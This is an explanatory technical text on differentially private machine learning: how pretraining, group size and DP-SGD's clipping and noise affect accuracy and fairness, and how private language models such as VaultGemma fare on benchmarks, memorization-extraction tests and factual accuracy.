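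Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that the benchmarks measure private learning. All ten CIFAR-10 classes are also ImageNet classes, so a network pretrained on ImageNet has already been trained to recognize them. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, classifies 96.2% of CIFAR-10 correctly without training on any of its images, which amounts to a guarantee of ε = 0. Some researchers pretrain on JFT, which belongs to Google, as if it were public, and treat ImageNet as sensitive although anyone can download it. Medical images are a better test, since the web may contain few like them. They cite one study in which private training came close to the best non-private results on chest X-rays after pretraining, but the study included no private network trained from scratch for comparison.

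Mokhtari and colleagues made that comparison on EyePACS, a set of retinal photographs graded for damage from diabetes. They report AUC, a measure on which random guessing scores 50% and perfect ranking scores 100%. The table shows their results for one type of Wide-ResNet, with δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Pretraining data | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 57.7% | 62.0% |
| ImageNet | 69.3% | 80.8% | 83.6% |

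Features learned from everyday photographs improved scores on retinal images. At ε = 8, pretraining raised the private score by 23 points and the non-private score by 22, so little of the benefit was specific to private training. All of these scores are well below the best non-private result, 95.1%. A large CLIP-type model with no training on retinal images scored 50.7%, no better than guessing. On chest X-rays at ε = 1, linear classifiers did best with ScatterNet's fixed filters, not with pretrained features.

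Mokhtari and colleagues added the techniques that had helped De and colleagues, in the same order, and found an almost steady improvement on CIFAR-10. On EyePACS, however, larger batches brought no consistent gain and augmentation usually lowered the score. They suggest that the larger batches left too few training steps, since EyePACS has only about 35,000 training images and they kept the number of passes through the data fixed.

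### Whether memorization disappears or moves

Pretraining can let a model predict the sensitive labels without memorizing anything. ScatterNet's filters are not learned from anyone's data, yet networks trained privately on its features came close to the accuracy those features allow without privacy. *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* cites work in which features learned from synthetic images also helped private training.

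A larger collection can also make rare examples common. A subpopulation that makes up one image in 1.28 million appears about once in ImageNet, but would appear about 3,100 times among 4 billion images from the same source. The pretrained network could then learn it without depending on any single image. De and colleagues give some evidence that the benefit of pretraining does not come from stored copies. They first removed only the near-duplicates of ImageNet's test images from JFT-300M. When they also removed the near-duplicates of ImageNet's training images and repeated the experiments, several results improved. They think this was because the removal also took out low-quality images.

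But a collection of 4 billion images has its own long tail, so a network may have to memorize the labels of its singletons during pretraining, and no privacy guarantee covers them. Most of these labels should be useless for ImageNet, because a subpopulation with a frequency of one in 4 billion would almost never appear there. Memorizing web images may therefore be largely a by-product of ordinary pretraining, not the reason that private accuracy improves. Researchers could test this by also limiting memorization during pretraining and measuring how much accuracy the final private network loses.

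If the sensitive data contain something that the web does not, pretraining on web data does not remove the need to memorize it or shift that need to the public data. For example, a hospital may have the only photograph of a rare retinal disease, with features that no public image shares. Because the photograph's label remains unpredictable after pretraining, a model trained privately can learn as little from the photograph as from the nightjar.

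## Why small and unusual groups lose more accuracy

A small average loss of accuracy can hide a large loss for some of the people a model serves. In theory, limiting memorization reduces accuracy most where many predictions depend on just one or two training examples. This is common in small groups and in groups whose members differ a lot from one another.

### The predicted loss for different groups

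A group here is all the examples that share an attribute, such as skin colour or dialect, and it can contain thousands of subpopulations. The large group in the table is Feldman's example with a memorization cap of 0.5. He extends it to a smaller group and a more varied one, again with ten labels and Zipf frequencies. The table also gives the share of singletons and their expected frequency (τ₁); *n* is the number of training examples in the group.

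| | Large group | Small group | Varied group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 50,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Subpopulations | 5,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Best achievable error | 1.8% | 11.3% | 10.7% |
| Singletons, as a share of training examples | 2% | 13% | 12% |
| Expected frequency of a singleton | 1.79/*n* | 0.70/*n* | 0.65/*n* |
| Error added by the cap | 1.5 points | 3.5 points | 3.1 points |

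The small group has fewer examples, and the varied group has more subpopulations. Either change cuts the average number of examples per subpopulation from ten to two. Singletons become about six times as common. Each one matters less, but the total loss still at least doubles. The figures stay the same if one model is trained on both the large and small groups, as long as neither group's labels help predict the other's.

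Small groups do not necessarily lose more accuracy. By the same formula, a group with 10,000 examples and only 1,000 subpopulations would lose about 1.4 points, slightly less than the large group.

Most of the inequality in this example exists without any cap. The best algorithm's error rate is already 9.5 percentage points higher on the small group than on the large one, and the cap widens the difference to 11.5 points. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) uses a measure from Esipova and colleagues that captures only the added inequality. For each group, it subtracts the private model's accuracy from the ordinary model's, then compares these losses between groups.

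### Experiments with unequal groups

*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* compared ordinary training with DP-SGD on tasks where one group had far fewer examples than another. The privacy target was ε below 10, with δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Task | Larger group | Smaller group | ε | Effect of private training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from photographs | 29,500 lighter-skinned faces | 500 darker-skinned faces | target below 10 | Accuracy fell more on darker-skinned faces |
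| Sentiment of tweets | 60,000 in Standard American English | 1,000 in African-American English | 3.87 and 8.99 | Almost no errors on the larger group, a much bigger drop on the smaller |
| Type of animal or plant | 20,574 birds | 1,119 ray-finned fish | 4.67 | Little change for large classes, much lower accuracy for small ones |
| Handwritten digits | about 6,000 images of "2" | 500 images of "8" | 6.23 | "2" fell from 99% to 98%, "8" from 97% to 77% |

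In two of these tasks, the groups differ in more than size. The lighter-skinned and darker-skinned faces came from different photo collections. In the tweet task, the study added an emoji to 90% of the tweets to speed up training. Each emoji indicated both sentiment and dialect, so accuracy on African-American English partly measures whether the model learned what a rare emoji meant. In the species task, both models did well on reptiles, a relatively small class, so size alone did not determine accuracy there either.

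The digit experiment has fewer such complications, and the study used it to find out which part of DP-SGD lowers accuracy. With clipping alone or noise alone, accuracy on "8" was 93%, only 4 points below ordinary training. With both, it was 20 points below. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so the network depended heavily on their gradients. The study suggests that without clipping, these gradients are large enough to outweigh the noise, and that without noise, even clipped gradients can update the parts of the network that other digits do not use. With both, the clipped gradients are about the same size as the noise.

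The class has 500 training images, and differential privacy at ε = 6.23 does not prevent an algorithm from learning a pattern they share. The 20-point accuracy loss must therefore come from DP-SGD and its settings.

### Long gradients and uncertain predictions

In *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens* (2021), Tran, Dinh and Fioretto looked for causes other than group size. They measured a group's excess loss (its expected loss under private training minus its loss without privacy) and split the excess from each training step into a part due to clipping and a part due to noise.

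The noise part is approximately

(η²/2) · Tr(*H*) · *C*²σ²,

where η is the learning rate, *C* the clipping threshold and σ the noise multiplier. Only Tr(*H*) differs between groups. It measures how sharply a group's loss curves as the parameters move. In a linear classifier, an example's contribution to it is proportional to the squared length of the input vector times 1 − Σ*p*ₖ², where *p*ₖ is the predicted probability of class *k*. With two classes, the second factor is 0.5 when the model is undecided and about 0.02 when it is 99% sure. The same noise therefore adds about 25 times as much loss for an undecided example as for a confident one. A group with many examples near the boundary between classes suffers more from noise, however large it is.

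The clipping loss tends to be larger for groups with longer gradients. Unusual examples often have long input vectors, which produce long gradients. In Tran and colleagues' experiments, a group's share of the data did not seem to be a major factor. Their theorem on clipping covers only extreme cases. It guarantees that a group making up 10% of the data has the larger clipping loss only if its average gradient is at least 24 times as long as that of the rest of the data.

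These effects also occur in simple models that memorize very little, so a larger accuracy loss for one group under DP-SGD is not enough to show that the group's labels needed memorizing. In networks that do memorize, these effects and reduced memorization can both lower accuracy. Zhang and colleagues (2026) link clipping and noise to weaker memorization of atypical examples.

### Compressed networks

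If limited memorization contributes to the inequality, the inequality should also appear when something other than privacy limits what a network can store. Compression is one such limit. It shrinks a trained network by pruning (removing weights) or quantization (storing each weight with fewer bits). *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) found that compression reduces accuracy on less frequent images, and that heavy pruning affects groups far more unequally than quantization does. The follow-up *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) pruned between 30% and 99% of the weights in networks trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. It compared populations of 30 models to separate the effect of compression from random differences between training runs.

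Feldman cites both papers as confirmation that groups lose different amounts of accuracy. The results fit his theory, and they cannot be due to privacy noise. But pruning can also damage features that many examples share, and the images it affected most were difficult for people too. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore be on ambiguous images rather than on clear images of rare things.

*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) measured social bias in language models instead of accuracy. After one kind of pruning, a Llama model's bias score for one group moved by 53 points on WinoBias, a test of gender stereotypes, while the overall score changed much less. The estimate for that group is imprecise, and the study does not link such changes to how rare a group is in the training data.

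### When private learners fail rare subpopulations

In *How unfair is private learning?*, Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) asked when a private learner must be unfair to be accurate. Their data have a few common subpopulations and many rare ones that together make up a small share of the data. They define unfairness as the error on the rare subpopulations minus the overall error. A learner can get every rare example wrong and still have a low overall error if the rare subpopulations make up a small enough share.

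Their central lemma applies to subpopulations with fewer than about (ln 2)/ε training examples. If δ is negligible, changing all the labels in such a subpopulation can at most double the probability of any prediction. A private learner must therefore mislabel the subpopulation with a probability above (1 − *p*)/3, where *p* is the prior probability of the most likely label. At ε = 0.1, the lemma covers subpopulations with up to five examples, and with two equally likely labels the probability of error is above 1/6. At ε = 1, it covers no subpopulation that appears in the data, but the limits on singletons derived from Feldman's theorem still apply.

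(The paper's first theorem assumes a private algorithm that never mislabels a subpopulation with two or more examples. If those labels are uncertain and unrelated to the others, no such algorithm exists. It would have to switch from one answer to another with certainty when two labels change, and at the budgets in the theorem privacy allows the new answer's probability to rise from zero to only about 4%. The second theorem allows errors on common subpopulations.)

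Sanyal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple algorithm for two labels. It flips each training label with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), then gives each subpopulation the majority of its labels. Its error rates follow from the binomial distribution:

| Training examples in the subpopulation | Error at ε = 0.1 | Error at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 26.9% |
| 5 | 45.3% | 12.4% |
| 101 | 31% | under 0.001% |
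| 1,001 | 6% | practically 0 |

In the paper's example, the training set has 100,000 examples. Eight common subpopulations make up 80% of the data, and 100,000 rare ones make up the rest. At ε = 0.1, the algorithm mislabels about 50% of new examples from the rare part and 10% of all new examples, a difference of 40 points. Most of this difference would exist without privacy. About 82% of the rare subpopulations never appear in the training set, so a learner that kept every label unchanged would still mislabel 41% of new examples from the rare part and 8% overall. Privacy raises the difference from 33 to 40 points. The paper's theorems also bound a private learner's total unfairness, without separating out the part that privacy adds.

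Very strict privacy can make a model fairer by lowering its accuracy for everyone. Sanyal and colleagues proved this for values of ε that shrink roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, and saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and a set of 21,000 law school records. At very small ε, the models did badly on both common and rare examples. Among models with acceptable overall accuracy, a smaller ε meant a larger accuracy gap between common and rare examples.

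Sanyal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test comes closest to Feldman's theory, because its rare group consists of test images that depend on memorized training images, according to Feldman and Zhang's scores. This choice of images favours the expected result, since ordinary networks classify them better because they memorize. On CelebA, Sanyal and colleagues split the portraits by 11 attributes and counted a combination as rare if it had fewer than 40 test images, or roughly 320 training images. Private training increased the disparity for these combinations, but not when they split the same portraits by 11 other attributes into groups of similar sizes.

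### Private models without larger disparities

Better private training can remove much of the added inequality. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, pretrained a network on everyday photographs and then trained it privately on chest X-rays. On MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,000 X-rays, the private network had an AUC of 79.5% at ε = 8, compared with 81.1% without privacy. (AUC is the measure on which guessing scores 50%.)

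They then compared the AUC of groups defined by age, sex, race and type of insurance with the overall AUC. Private and ordinary networks had similar disparities on average over 20 training runs. The differences between their disparities varied more for small groups but centred on zero at every group size. However, the largest disparity on MIMIC-CXR shrank as the privacy guarantee weakened from ε = 0.5 to ε = 8.

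Berrada and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 without pretraining, to test whether disparities between classes result from low overall accuracy. Accuracy varied more between classes in a private network with 81% overall accuracy than in an ordinary one with 93%. When they stopped training an ordinary network early, at about 80%, its accuracy on cats, the worst class, was similar to the private network's. DP-SGD therefore reduced accuracy on cats no more than lower overall accuracy alone would. Still, compared with a fully trained ordinary network, the private network loses more accuracy on cats than on most other classes.

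Some earlier findings may also be due to chance. Berrada and colleagues trained 50 networks at each privacy budget and found that individual private networks often overpredicted one class and underpredicted a similar one. One network recognized only about 45% of the cats, although most of the images it labelled "cat" were cats. Averaging the parameters over training steps removed much of this variation.

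The results changed when a class became rare enough. With about 500 cats in the training set, the private network never predicted "cat", so its accuracy on cats was zero, while its overall accuracy was about 75%. Cars are easier to recognize, and cutting their number to a half or a quarter did not put private networks at a disadvantage compared with ordinary ones of equal overall accuracy, but cutting it to a tenth did.

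Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, prove an upper limit on how much privacy can change a model's fairness. Their argument has two steps:

1. If the private and ordinary models have nearly the same parameters, they can disagree only on examples near the decision boundary. The possible change in a group's accuracy is therefore small if the model classifies most of that group with a wide margin.
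2. With *d* parameters and *n* examples, the distance between the two models shrinks in proportion to √*d*/(ε*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors.

On about 182,000 CelebA records, privacy could change the average difference between each sex's accuracy and the overall accuracy by at most 9.75 points. This limit was calculated for logistic regression at ε = 1, with sex as the only sensitive attribute. Under the same conditions, the limit was 0.26 points on about 1.5 million records from folktables, a set of US census data. The folktables limit is a strong guarantee that any effect is small, but the CelebA limit leaves room for a substantial one.

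Neither study measures groups as rare as Feldman's singletons. Men and women are large groups, and X-rays of patients from different demographic groups have much in common, so a network can learn about one group from the others. A disease with a single X-ray in the training set would hardly affect any group's average accuracy. Berrada and colleagues acknowledge that private models may need groups of some minimum size to avoid larger disparities. They also say that the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 networks is in a range that does not yet require memorizing individual examples.

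Another reason the limit of Mangold and colleagues holds is that their theorem covers regularized models with a strongly convex loss. Replacing one of *n* training examples moves such a model's parameters by an amount of order 1/*n*. The model therefore memorizes very little even when trained without privacy, so private training has little memorization to remove.

### Remedies and what they give up

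The remedy with the best experimental support is to make private training more accurate for everyone through pretraining, large batches and parameter averaging. This does not require group labels. More data from the small group should also help, though for some groups no more data may exist. In Feldman's example, increasing the small group from 10,000 to 50,000 examples lowers its loss from 3.5 to 1.5 points without weakening anyone's privacy.

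Ordinary machine learning often gives rare examples more weight or repeats them, but DP-SGD cannot simply do the same. If the clipped gradients from a small group were multiplied by ten, each example could contribute up to 10*C*, and the noise would have to grow tenfold to hide it. Applying the weights before clipping would preserve the guarantee, but would have no effect on gradients already longer than *C*. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* notes that one method for achieving good accuracy in every subgroup needs at least 8,000 training iterations on the same data, which would use up a very large privacy budget.

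*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) gives each group its own clipping threshold, so a group with long gradients can keep more of its influence. Tran and colleagues point out that adapting the thresholds to the groups uses extra privacy budget. For all groups to have the same guarantee, the noise must also match the largest threshold, which makes the updates noisier for everyone.

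Tran and colleagues instead add two penalties to the loss. One penalizes differences between groups in the effect of clipping, and the other penalizes differences in how close the groups' examples are to the decision boundary. On a set of bank records, well-chosen penalties brought the excess losses of the larger and smaller groups closer together and reduced both. The method slows training, and choosing the strength of the penalties automatically would use more of the privacy budget.

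*Fairness Meets Privacy* (2025) combines DP-SGD with demographic parity, the requirement that a model predict each label equally often in every group. Its bound on the remaining unfairness includes a term of at most √(2π/*N*), where *N* is the size of the smallest group. This limit is 0.25 for a group of 100 people and 0.025 for a group of 10,000. The term comes from estimating a group's predictions from a limited sample, so it would remain even without privacy protection. Demographic parity also does not guarantee equal accuracy, since a model can predict a label equally often in two groups but be wrong more often in one.

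Feldman suggests giving groups different privacy budgets, but does not test the idea. In his example, ε = ln 6 (about 1.8) is equivalent to the cap on memorization, so raising ε to about 2.1 for the small group alone would lower its minimum loss from 3.5 points to the large group's 1.5. Actual losses may be higher than these minimums, so equalizing them could require a larger increase in ε. The small group would also have weaker privacy protection, even though its unusual members may be the easiest to identify.

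## Language models trained with differential privacy

Many of the facts people want from a language model, such as the author of an obscure book or the dose of a rarely used drug, appear in only a few passages of its training data. Training with differential privacy should weaken the model's recall of these facts first, as it does for the label of a nightjar that appears only once in the training data. Results from experiments on language models are mostly consistent with this, but few of the experiments separate the loss of rare facts from the general effects of weaker training.

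### Scaling laws for private training

A language model learns by predicting tokens, and its loss is low when it gives the right tokens a high probability. A loss of *L* means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among e^*L* equally likely tokens. Scaling laws predict this loss before training from quantities such as model size and the amount of data. For ordinary training, a common rule is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) works out how the best settings change under differential privacy.

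"Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models" treats the loss as a function of the number of parameters, the number of training steps, and the noise-batch ratio, which is the noise multiplier divided by the batch size. Because gradients are clipped to length 1, this ratio measures the noise left in the average gradient. To estimate the function, the researchers trained BERT models, which fill in missing words, with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters. They trained with no noise and at 18 noise-batch ratios, then interpolated between the results.

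Neither ε nor the size of the dataset appears in this function. Both affect the loss through the noise that the privacy guarantee requires. For a given ε, dataset and amount of computation, McKenna and colleagues therefore proceed in three steps:

1. List the combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps that use this amount of computation, which is about 6 × parameters × batch size × tokens per sequence × steps.
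2. Use a privacy accountant to find the noise-batch ratio for each combination.
3. Choose the combination with the lowest predicted loss.

In ordinary training, ten steps with 100 examples each do about as much as one step with 1,000, as long as batches are not too large. In private training, every step adds fresh noise, so larger batches are better. Larger batches also need more computation, so the model has to be smaller to stay within the same compute budget. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. For ε between 1 and 10, it usually works well to train on 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter.

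A smaller model can also store less. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, at which a model with 100 million parameters could hold about 45 megabytes of memorized text and one with 10 billion could hold 4.5 gigabytes. An engineer who follows the private scaling law therefore limits memorization through both noise and a smaller model.

More computation eventually does little to reduce the noise-batch ratio. While batches are a tiny part of the dataset, doubling their size nearly halves the ratio. But larger batches use each example more often, so at some point the noise needed for the same guarantee grows almost as fast as the batch. Only more data or a weaker guarantee can then reduce the ratio much further. The table gives the predicted saturation point for ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁸.

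| Training examples | Useful computation (operations) | Best model size | Batch size | Loss | Equally likely choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 4.6 million | 4,100 | 6.65 | 770 |
| 1 million | 8.8 × 10¹⁸ | 19 million | 23,000 | 4.62 | 101 |
| 10 million | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 49 million | 220,000 | 2.81 | 17 |
| 100 million | 4.4 × 10²² | 330 million | 880,000 | 1.66 | 5 |

Collecting more data can lower the loss as much as a large increase in ε. With 1 million examples, ε would have to rise from 4 to 64 to match the loss reached with 10 million examples at ε = 4. The noise also hinders training even when ε is so large that the privacy guarantee is practically meaningless. At ε = 1,000, the best ratio of tokens to parameters behaved more like the ratio at ε = 1 than like the ratio without privacy.

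These predictions go well beyond the experiments. In the row for 100 million examples, each example would be used about 430 times, but the BERT models trained for less than one pass over their data. McKenna and colleagues note that their results apply best where each person can supply new text every time. They also held the actual batch size at 1,024 and assumed that only the noise-batch ratio mattered. When they tested this assumption, smaller batches sometimes gave a lower loss at the same ratio, which they could not explain.

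Average loss also depends mostly on common words and patterns, so a scaling law can predict it accurately and still give little information about which facts the model has learned.

### VaultGemma's benchmark scores

Google used a revised version of these laws to plan VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (*VaultGemma*, 2025) trained it from scratch with DP-SGD on the same 13 trillion tokens as an earlier model, Gemma 2 27B. The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. It covers pretraining, so it avoids the objection of Tramèr and colleagues that private fine-tuning leaves web data unprotected. The final loss was within 1% of the value predicted with the revised laws.

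The table compares VaultGemma with two models trained without differential privacy, Gemma 3 1B and the much older GPT-2. The last column shows the share of Gemma 3's advantage over random guessing that VaultGemma keeps.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA (social situations) | 33% | 46.16% | 49.28% | not given | 80% |
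| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50% | 68.00% | 77.37% | 70.51% | 66% |
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 25% | 51.78% | 71.34% | 51.10% | 58% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 25% | 39.09% | 61.04% | 47.91% | 39% |
| TriviaQA (trivia, without answer choices) | about 0% | 11.24% | 39.75% | 6.00% | 28% |

As the long-tail theory would predict, the relative loss is largest on TriviaQA, where many answers depend on facts that few documents mention. It is smaller on PIQA, where the model chooses which of two methods would work for a household task. A model can learn this kind of knowledge from many texts.

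GPT-2, which was trained without privacy protection, shows the same pattern more strongly. It has about 75% of Gemma 3's advantage on PIQA but only 15% on TriviaQA. A model that is weaker for other reasons can therefore also lose more on trivia than on other tasks. HellaSwag also fits the pattern poorly, since it tests whether a model can recognize a sensible continuation rather than recall an obscure fact.

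Comparing VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B and GPT-2 also does not isolate the effect of privacy. Gemma 3 1B is about the same size as VaultGemma, but Google trained it with newer methods and different data. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and was trained on far less text. The test conditions for VaultGemma's HellaSwag score are also unclear. The technical report lists 39.09% as the result without worked examples in the prompt, while Google's model card lists it as the result with ten.

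Comparing models of equal size also leaves out most of the computation that private training needs. VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or 53,000 per parameter. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same computation would be enough to train a non-private model with about 50 billion parameters. Such a model would presumably do much better than Gemma 3 1B, so private training loses more accuracy for a given amount of computation than the table suggests.

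### One sequence against the noise

VaultGemma's training settings allow an estimate of how much the model could learn from a single sequence. Its 13 trillion training tokens form about 12.7 billion sequences. Training took 100,000 steps with batches of about 518,000 sequences, so the average sequence was used about four times. Each use adds at most the clipping threshold, *C*, so the average sequence can add at most about 4*C* in the direction of its gradient.

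The noise multiplier is 0.614, so by the same calculation as for the nightjar, the noise in that direction adds up to 0.614 × √100,000 · *C*, or about 194*C*. The sequence's contribution is about 2% of that. In this simplified picture, training on the sequence can raise the chance of any particular prediction by less than one percentage point.

The formal guarantee is much looser and would allow an increase of up to 76 points at ε = 2. One reason is that it assumes an attacker who sees every update. In a single step, a sequence can contribute *C* against noise of only 0.614*C*, so the attacker can sometimes detect its contribution.

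Facts that recur can still stand out from the noise. If about 48 sequences push the model in the same direction, their total contribution equals the noise. With 240 sequences, only one in 53 million, it is five times as large. In practice, a fact should need to appear in more sequences than this, because different texts about the same fact produce different gradients.

Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain the guarantee similarly in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement. The model essentially does not know information that appears in only one sequence, but it can generally provide information that appears in many.

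### The search for memorized text

Sinha and colleagues also checked directly for memorized text by running the usual 50-token extraction test on about 1 million training samples, spread evenly over the data's sources. VaultGemma never reproduced a continuation, either exactly or with differences of up to 10%. The ordinary Gemma models in the comparison all reproduced some of their training text.

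Finding nothing in a million samples shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about three in a million for text drawn in the same way. If that limit held for the whole training set, up to about 38,000 of its 12.7 billion sequences could be recoverable with this test.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that random samples consist mostly of text that appears once, which ordinary models also seldom memorize. They tested VaultGemma on about 15,000 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. Each passage's opening had only one continuation in the Pile, and they excluded continuations that merely repeated a few tokens. After checks, 14,460 passages remained.

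VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of the continuations exactly. Gemma 2 2B, a model with twice as many parameters and similar training data, reproduced 10.9%, and Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 10.7%. When Diwan and colleagues allowed five attempts with some randomness, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8% and Gemma 2 2B's to 13.6%. With continuations of 75 tokens instead of 50, the rates were 4.3% for VaultGemma and 7.8% for Gemma 2 2B.

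This is consistent with the privacy guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time and weakens with each copy. Five copies raise ε from 2 to 10, and 48 copies raise it to 96, which gives no meaningful protection. VaultGemma's data contained many repetitions, partly because Google sampled some documents up to seven times to give better sources more weight. Removing duplicates before training would reduce this problem.

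Five copies would contribute only about 20*C* against noise of 194*C*, so most of the reproduced passages probably appeared far more often in VaultGemma's training data. This is plausible because those data are many times larger than the Pile. In one example, the model completed a hash that appears in code many websites copy. The hash is a random-looking string, so the model could hardly have guessed it. Other passages may be predictable enough for a model to complete without having seen them. Diwan and colleagues could not inspect the training data, so they could not count copies or confirm that each passage was there. Testing similar passages written after VaultGemma's training would show how many continuations a model can guess.

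Diwan and colleagues also tried 200 simple prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names. Two answers matched real people. This is weak evidence of memorization, as they acknowledge, because the details may have come from many pages or been partly guessed.

The results of the two tests are compatible. Google's random samples show that VaultGemma rarely reproduces ordinary training text, and they were sensitive enough to detect memorization in other Gemma models. The passages from the Pile show that privacy for single sequences does not prevent a model from memorizing widely copied text. This limit partly helps accuracy, since a model needs to learn common quotations and standard code, but it leaves a person whose address appears on hundreds of pages with little formal protection.

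### False statements from private models

A model that has not learned a fact may omit it or invent one. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, measured how often private models invent facts. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and no training data from after 2020, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles about AI and 231 about science, all of which appeared after GPT-J's training data ended.

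Ramesh and colleagues then gave each model the title of an article and had it write the text. Another language model split the text into short claims and checked each claim against the real article. The FactScore is the share of claims that the article supported. The table gives the average scores, including those for a control model fine-tuned without privacy on older Wikipedia articles only. This control shows the effect of learning the format without the new facts.

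| Training | FactScore, AI articles | FactScore, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J without fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned on older articles only | 30.3% | 52.6% |
| Fine-tuned on all articles, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Fine-tuned on all articles, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned on all articles, no privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |

Compared with the control model, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score on AI articles by 7.4 points. Private fine-tuning raised it by 3.5 points at ε = 16 and by 1.3 points at ε = 8. On science articles, the gains were 3.5 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.0 at ε = 16 and 0.9 at ε = 8. The private models therefore learned some of the new facts, but fewer than the ordinary one. On articles from GPT-J's original training data, private and ordinary fine-tuning produced similar scores, so the noise apparently did not damage what the model had already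 learned.

Some of the errors were large. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that uses AI to develop algorithms, but the private models described it as a shooter video game. The ordinary model was also wrong, describing it as a generator of molecular structures.

The differences in FactScore are small and depend partly on which language model checks the claims. When Ramesh and colleagues used a different model to split and check the claims about science, the ordinary model was only 1 to 2 points ahead at their main setting. With more randomness in the generated text, the difference nearly disappeared. The private runs also used batches of 4,096 sequences instead of 8, and other different settings, so the noise may not be the only cause of the differences.

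Human ratings are stronger evidence than automatic scores. Five computer science students checked claims from 30 of the AI articles, written by the ordinary model and by the private one with ε = 16. In half of the articles, both models had a FactScore of at least 50%. For these, the students rated 51% of the ordinary model's claims as true, compared with 43% of the private model's, and found that the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's. In the other half, they rated similar shares as true (18% and 17%), but the source supported 19% of the ordinary model's claims and only 9% of the private model's. The automatic scores may therefore understate the difference between the models.

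On science topics, the private model with ε = 16 often had lower perplexity than the ordinary model, meaning it predicted text better, but more of its claims were false. Scaling laws and benchmarks based on average loss may therefore underestimate how much privacy harms a model.

### Why noise may produce false claims

Ramesh and colleagues connect their results with a theorem that Kalai and Vempala published in 2024. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things occur. According to the theorem, a calibrated model generates false claims at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The share of these facts, called singletons, estimates the total probability of facts missing from the training data. A calibrated model must assign that probability to statements that are also missing from the data, many of which are false.

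A model can produce fewer false statements by being overconfident about facts it has seen. Privacy noise tends to increase false statements because it moves probability to statements that never appeared in training. Ramesh and colleagues showed this with a toy model that counts which word follows which. Of 25,000 possible statements, 2,000 were true, and the model learned from a sample of 200. Adding privacy noise to the counts increased the share of false statements the model produced. Repeating some of the training facts ten times modestly reduced that share.

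The private versions of GPT-J also spread their predictions over more tokens than the ordinary version, and the spread was greater at smaller ε. This fits the explanation, but a less certain model does not necessarily make more false claims.

Pretraining gave a similar result. On the AI articles, VaultGemma's FactScore was 43.2%, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B and 49.4% for Gemma 2 2B. On the science articles, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, about the same as GPT-2's 39.1%, even though VaultGemma's training data probably included those articles and GPT-2's could not have. Gemma 2 2B is the most useful comparison because it was trained on the same mixture of data, but it is twice as large.

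### How often a fact must recur

Ramesh and colleagues invented facts such as "the capital of zephyria is mordath" to measure how many repetitions a private model needs to learn a fact. Each fact appeared 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 or 60 times in every pass over the data, with five facts at each frequency. They trained GPT-2 on these facts for 15 passes, starting either from the pretrained model or from random parameters. They counted a fact as learned if the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 50%.

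| ε | Noise multiplier | Repetitions per pass needed by pretrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0 | 1 |
| 1,311 | 0.1 | 7 or 30 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 60 |
| 13 | 0.7 | more than 60 |
| 6 | 1.0 | more than 60 |

The paper gives both 7 and 30 for ε = 1,311, but 7 fits its comparison with the randomly initialized model, which needed 30. With more noise than that, that model learned none of the facts, even at 60 repetitions per pass.

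The experiment supports the general prediction that private models need more repetition. It also shows that pretraining helps a model learn a new fact, even when the answer could not be inferred from the pretraining data. A pretrained model has already learned the form of a sentence about a capital, so it has less to learn from the noisy gradients.

The thresholds are unlikely to carry over to a model like VaultGemma. At these frequencies, the facts make up only 580 training examples per pass, and Ramesh and colleagues used batches of 64, which gives about 136 steps in total. With a noise multiplier of 1, a fact that appears 60 times per pass could contribute up to 900*C* in one direction over the whole run, while the noise in that direction would reach only about 12*C*. By this simple calculation, the model should have learned the fact easily.

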